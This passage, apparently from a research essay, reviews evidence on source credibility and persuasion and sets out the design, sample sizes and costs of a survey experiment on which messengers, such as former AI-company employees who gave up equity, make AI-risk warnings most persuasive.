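The gaps in the last column reflect everything that differs between two advertisements, including the messenger. Hewitt and colleagues also had assistants record whether the main speaker was, for example, a politician, a woman, a Republican, a health worker or an ordinary person. They checked whether these and other features predicted which advertisements worked. Only one of 39 comparisons gave consistent results across the sets of elections they could compare, and it concerned how pushy the advertisement was. For every type of messenger, either the direction or the statistical significance of the result changed from one set to another.

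These comparisons are descriptive, because campaigns chose their speakers to suit their scripts. An advertisement with a nurse in 2020 was probably about the pandemic, so its success or failure might have had nothing to do with her. Still, the inconsistency is a reason to test former AI employees more than once, since a result from the weeks after Coxon's resignation may not hold a year later.

Opinions about AI are probably easier to change than votes. The texts described earlier, about AI's energy use and little-known policies, had much larger effects than these advertisements. But differences between messages can be small even outside elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, in which every message helped by between 1 and 3 percentage points, so the best was only 2 points more effective than the worst.

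### Why laboratory effects look larger

Older research on sources gives much more impressive figures. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and 16% when the comparison was between an expert and a non-expert. With two groups of equal size, a share of explained variation *R*² converts to SDs as

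difference in SDs = 2 × √(*R*² / (1 − *R*²))

which gives 0.63 SD for sources in general and 0.87 SD for expertise. However, the 9% is an average among studies that reported significant findings, and this selection inflates it.

Suppose the true effect is 0.2 SD and many laboratories each compare two groups of 40 people. A result counts as significant only if it exceeds about 0.44 SD. About 14% of the laboratories would get a significant result in the right direction, and those results would average about 0.55 SD. A review of only those results would estimate the effect at nearly three times its true size. Coppock and colleagues make the same point with their own data. If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen four, three of them suggesting that advertisements backfire.

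A newer meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), did not select results by statistical significance. It combined 53 data sets with 4,502 people in total. Credible sources were 0.42 SD more persuasive than noncredible ones immediately after the message (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.51).

This is still much larger than the effect a former AI employee is likely to have. The data sets averaged only 85 people, and the four largest effects listed, from 1.38 to 1.62 SD, all came from groups of fewer than 50. The largest data set, with 270 people, showed a difference of −0.05 SD. The reviewers may have missed small studies with unremarkable results, although they searched for unpublished work.

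The older experiments also compared extremes of credibility. Kumkale and colleagues included only studies that had both a credible and a noncredible source, and excluded those in which participants didn't see the difference. A scientist and a former AI researcher are both fairly credible, so they should differ less in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did.

Finally, many laboratory participants had little to judge by except the source. Nearly half of the studies used topics on which participants were unlikely to have an opinion, such as a fictitious product. The source mattered most when people had no opinion on the topic and knew little about it.

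| Participants | Effect of credibility immediately | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 SD | 0.35 SD |
| No existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 SD | 0.29 SD |
| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 SD | 0.16 SD |

After the news of September 2026, most Americans probably have some opinion about AI, so the last two rows are the better guide. If two AI messengers differ in credibility by a quarter as much as the laboratory sources did, and the difference in persuasion shrinks in proportion, the messenger effect would be 0.06 to 0.08 SD, or about 3 to 4 percentage points. This is a guess, but it suggests the size of effect an experiment should be able to detect. A stated sacrifice is only one of the differences between these messengers, so its effect may well be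 smaller.

### How quickly the effects fade

Across all the data sets, the advantage of a credible source fell from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD by the follow-up, about two weeks later on average. The advantage was largest at first, and fell fastest, among people who had no opinion and little knowledge.

Some of this happens because people forget what a trusted source told them. A message that people first discounted because of its source can also become more persuasive over time. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) reviewed experiments on this effect in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found it was more likely when the arguments were strong and people learned about the source after the message. Someone who dismisses an executive's warning as marketing could therefore remember the warning a month later but forget why she dismissed it.

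Reminding people of the source may keep the gap from closing, and repeating the message may help too. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues include, the credible source began with an advantage of 0.35 SD. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.75 SD among people who were reminded of the source and 0.02 SD among the others. Johnson and Watkins found in 1971 that the advantage fell from 1.62 to 0.39 SD over four weeks when people received a message once, but only from 1.38 to 1.29 SD when the message was repeated. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 people, so all of them are imprecise. But if the pattern is right, a researcher whose resignation is mentioned in every news story could keep an advantage that someone who writes a single post would lose.

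Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe an emerging consensus that political messages have limited effects in general elections and that any effects soon disappear. Researchers know much less about whether some messages' effects last longer than others. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an advertisement could do worse in an immediate test and still be the better choice because its effect persists. The same could be true of messengers.

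Effects also shrink outside surveys, where people are free to ignore a message. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that in the 2020 elections below the presidential level, an advertisement's effect in the field was about one-hundredth of its effect in a survey. A survey experiment can still identify the better messenger if all the effects shrink by the same proportion, but Hewitt and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether they do.

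### Seven arms

An experiment on AI warnings could give six groups the same text and vary only the description of its author. A seventh group would read something unrelated.

| Arm | Description of the author |
|---|---|
| Scientist | A university scientist who studies AI |
| Executive | An executive at a leading AI company |
| Activist | The head of a group that campaigns for AI regulation |
| Serving employee | A researcher at a leading AI company |
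| Former employee | A researcher who resigned from a leading AI company last month |
| Former employee with stated sacrifice | A researcher who resigned from a leading AI company last month and gave up $2 million in shares by leaving |
| No message | None |

The text would have to leave out inside testimony. It might argue that companies are building systems they do not know how to control, and that a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe. Participants would then say whether they think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and whether they support a particular safety law. Questions about the author's credibility should come afterwards, so that they don't draw attention to the author before participants give their views on AI.

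Comparing the two former employees isolates the effect of the stated sacrifice, which helps campaigns decide whether to mention the equity when they introduce a former employee. Comparing the serving employee with the former employee who doesn't mention equity gives the effect of having resigned. Comparing the scientist with the serving employee gives the effect of working at an AI company.

But "gave up $2 million" also implies that the company valued this researcher highly, so if the sacrifice arm does better, readers may have been impressed by her seniority. An extra arm could keep her seniority the same by describing a former employee who had $2 million in shares and kept them. The arm that doesn't mention shares would still be needed, because keeping them might put readers off, just as choosing not to install solar panels may have hurt the ambassadors in Connecticut. With all three versions,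 researchers could tell whether giving up shares helps or keeping them hurts.

Another useful addition is the same warning without an author, to provide the second baseline described earlier.

### How many people it needs

The sample sizes below come from the formula for the smallest detectable difference, applied to a yes/no question that divides people evenly. The costs are based on $2.50 per participant, the price campaign professionals quoted to Hewitt and colleagues for testing advertisements.

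| Smallest detectable difference | People per arm | People in seven arms | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 11,200 | $28,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 30,800 | $77,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 68,600 | $171,500 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 274,400 | $686,000 |

The version that can detect a 3-point effect would need almost as many people as all 59 of the 2016 advertising experiments combined. A large foundation or advocacy group could afford that, but few academics could.

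Researchers who care most about sacrifice could use arms of unequal size, with 9,800 people in each of the two former-employee arms and 4,400 in each of the others. This would take 41,600 people and cost about $104,000. The experiment could then detect a 2-point effect of sacrifice and 3-point differences between the other messengers.

Asking for people's views beforehand would reduce these sample sizes. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.7, detecting 2 points would take about 5,000 people per arm instead of 9,800. Participants who have just answered a question may stick to their answer, though, so the first survey should take place several days earlier and cover other subjects too, as Hovland and Weiss's did.

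The researchers should also state in advance that their main comparison is the one that tests sacrifice. Six messengers make 15 pairs, and a standard correction for testing every pair would raise the sample needed to detect a 3-point difference from 4,400 to about 7,900 people per arm.

With 9,800 people per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two former employees would be 1.4 points. If they did equally well, the experiment would practically rule out a benefit of more than 1.4 points from mentioning the equity. A smaller benefit could still be worth having, because adding a sentence about shares costs a campaign nothing.

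Measuring the effect again two weeks later would require a much larger sample. If a 3-point effect faded as fast as the average in the laboratory studies, about 1.6 points would remain, and detecting that would take more than 14,000 people per arm answering a second survey. Researchers could remind a random half of the participants of the warning's author, to test whether reminders preserve the effect, as they did in Kelman and Hovland's study.

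### Whether readers notice the author

An experiment that varies the byline fails if participants don't read it. Coppock and colleagues checked whether participants had noticed their videos, and 92% to 95% of people who had watched a campaign advertisement said they had seen one, compared with 2% to 4% of those who had not. After its questions about AI, the AI experiment should ask participants who wrote the text and what, if anything, the author gave up by leaving.

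Poor attention makes effects harder to find. If only 70% of readers notice the line about shares, a 3-point effect on those readers shrinks to 2.1 points overall, and detecting it takes about 8,900 people per arm.

It would be a mistake to fix this by dropping everyone who failed the check. A $2 million loss is more memorable than a job title, so the sacrifice arm might keep some careless readers whom the other arm would lose. The two groups would then no longer be comparable. The main analysis should include everyone, and a second one can adjust for what readers believed:

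effect of believing in the sacrifice ≈ difference in opinion between the arms / difference in the share who believe she made a sacrifice

Suppose 90% of readers in the sacrifice arm think she gave up something valuable, but 30% in the other arm assume it without being told. A 2-point difference in opinion would then imply an effect of about 3.3 points on the readers whose belief changed (2 / 0.6). This estimate holds only if the sentence about shares doesn't affect readers' opinions in any other way, such as by making her seem more senior.

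### Several texts and several speakers

As with the videos discussed earlier, one text is not enough. Using five texts, each paired with every messenger, would give a more general answer with little loss of precision. If the messenger effect varied between texts with a standard deviation of 1 point, its standard error with 4,400 people per arm would rise only from about 1.07 to 1.16 points. Each pairing would have just 880 readers, too few to show which text suited which messenger, but researchers would have a better estimate of the average effect across texts.

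Names pose a similar problem. "A university scientist" is vague, while a famous scientist brings a personal reputation. Researchers could invent several people and randomly assign their roles, so that the same name belongs to a scientist in one arm and an activist in another. Any effect of the names would then cancel out on average. Researchers should tell participants at the end that the people were fictitious.

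The test of sacrifice could use real speakers, which would make the warnings more believable without deceiving participants. Everyone could read the same warning from Coxon, with some told only that he resigned from Anthropic and others told that he also left before any of his equity there vested. Several less famous former employees would be better, because many people have already heard of Coxon, some know about the equity, and others have read about his alleged backers.

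### Revealing outside backing

Coxon's critics tried to undermine him by pointing to his connections. Another arm could test whether this works by describing the same former employee who gave up her shares and adding that a group campaigning for AI regulation had helped publicize her warning. If support were lower than in the original sacrifice arm, the group's backing would have reduced her influence. The 2016 advertisements are weak evidence that it would not, since outside groups' ads did no worse than candidates' ads, but nobody had told those viewers that the sponsor was a reason for suspicion.

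A sacrifice might also protect a speaker from this kind of attack. Testing this takes four arms: a former employee with and without the stated sacrifice, each with and without the backing. Researchers would compare the damage from the backing with and without the sacrifice. Because this is a difference between two differences, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 8,700 people in each arm, twice as many as a simple comparison.

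The experiment should also vary when readers learn about the backing. A campaign that discloses its backing would do so at the start, whereas a critic usually reveals it after people have heard the warning. If the research on the sleeper effect applies here, a late revelation could make the warning less persuasive that day, but this effect could partly wear off within two weeks.
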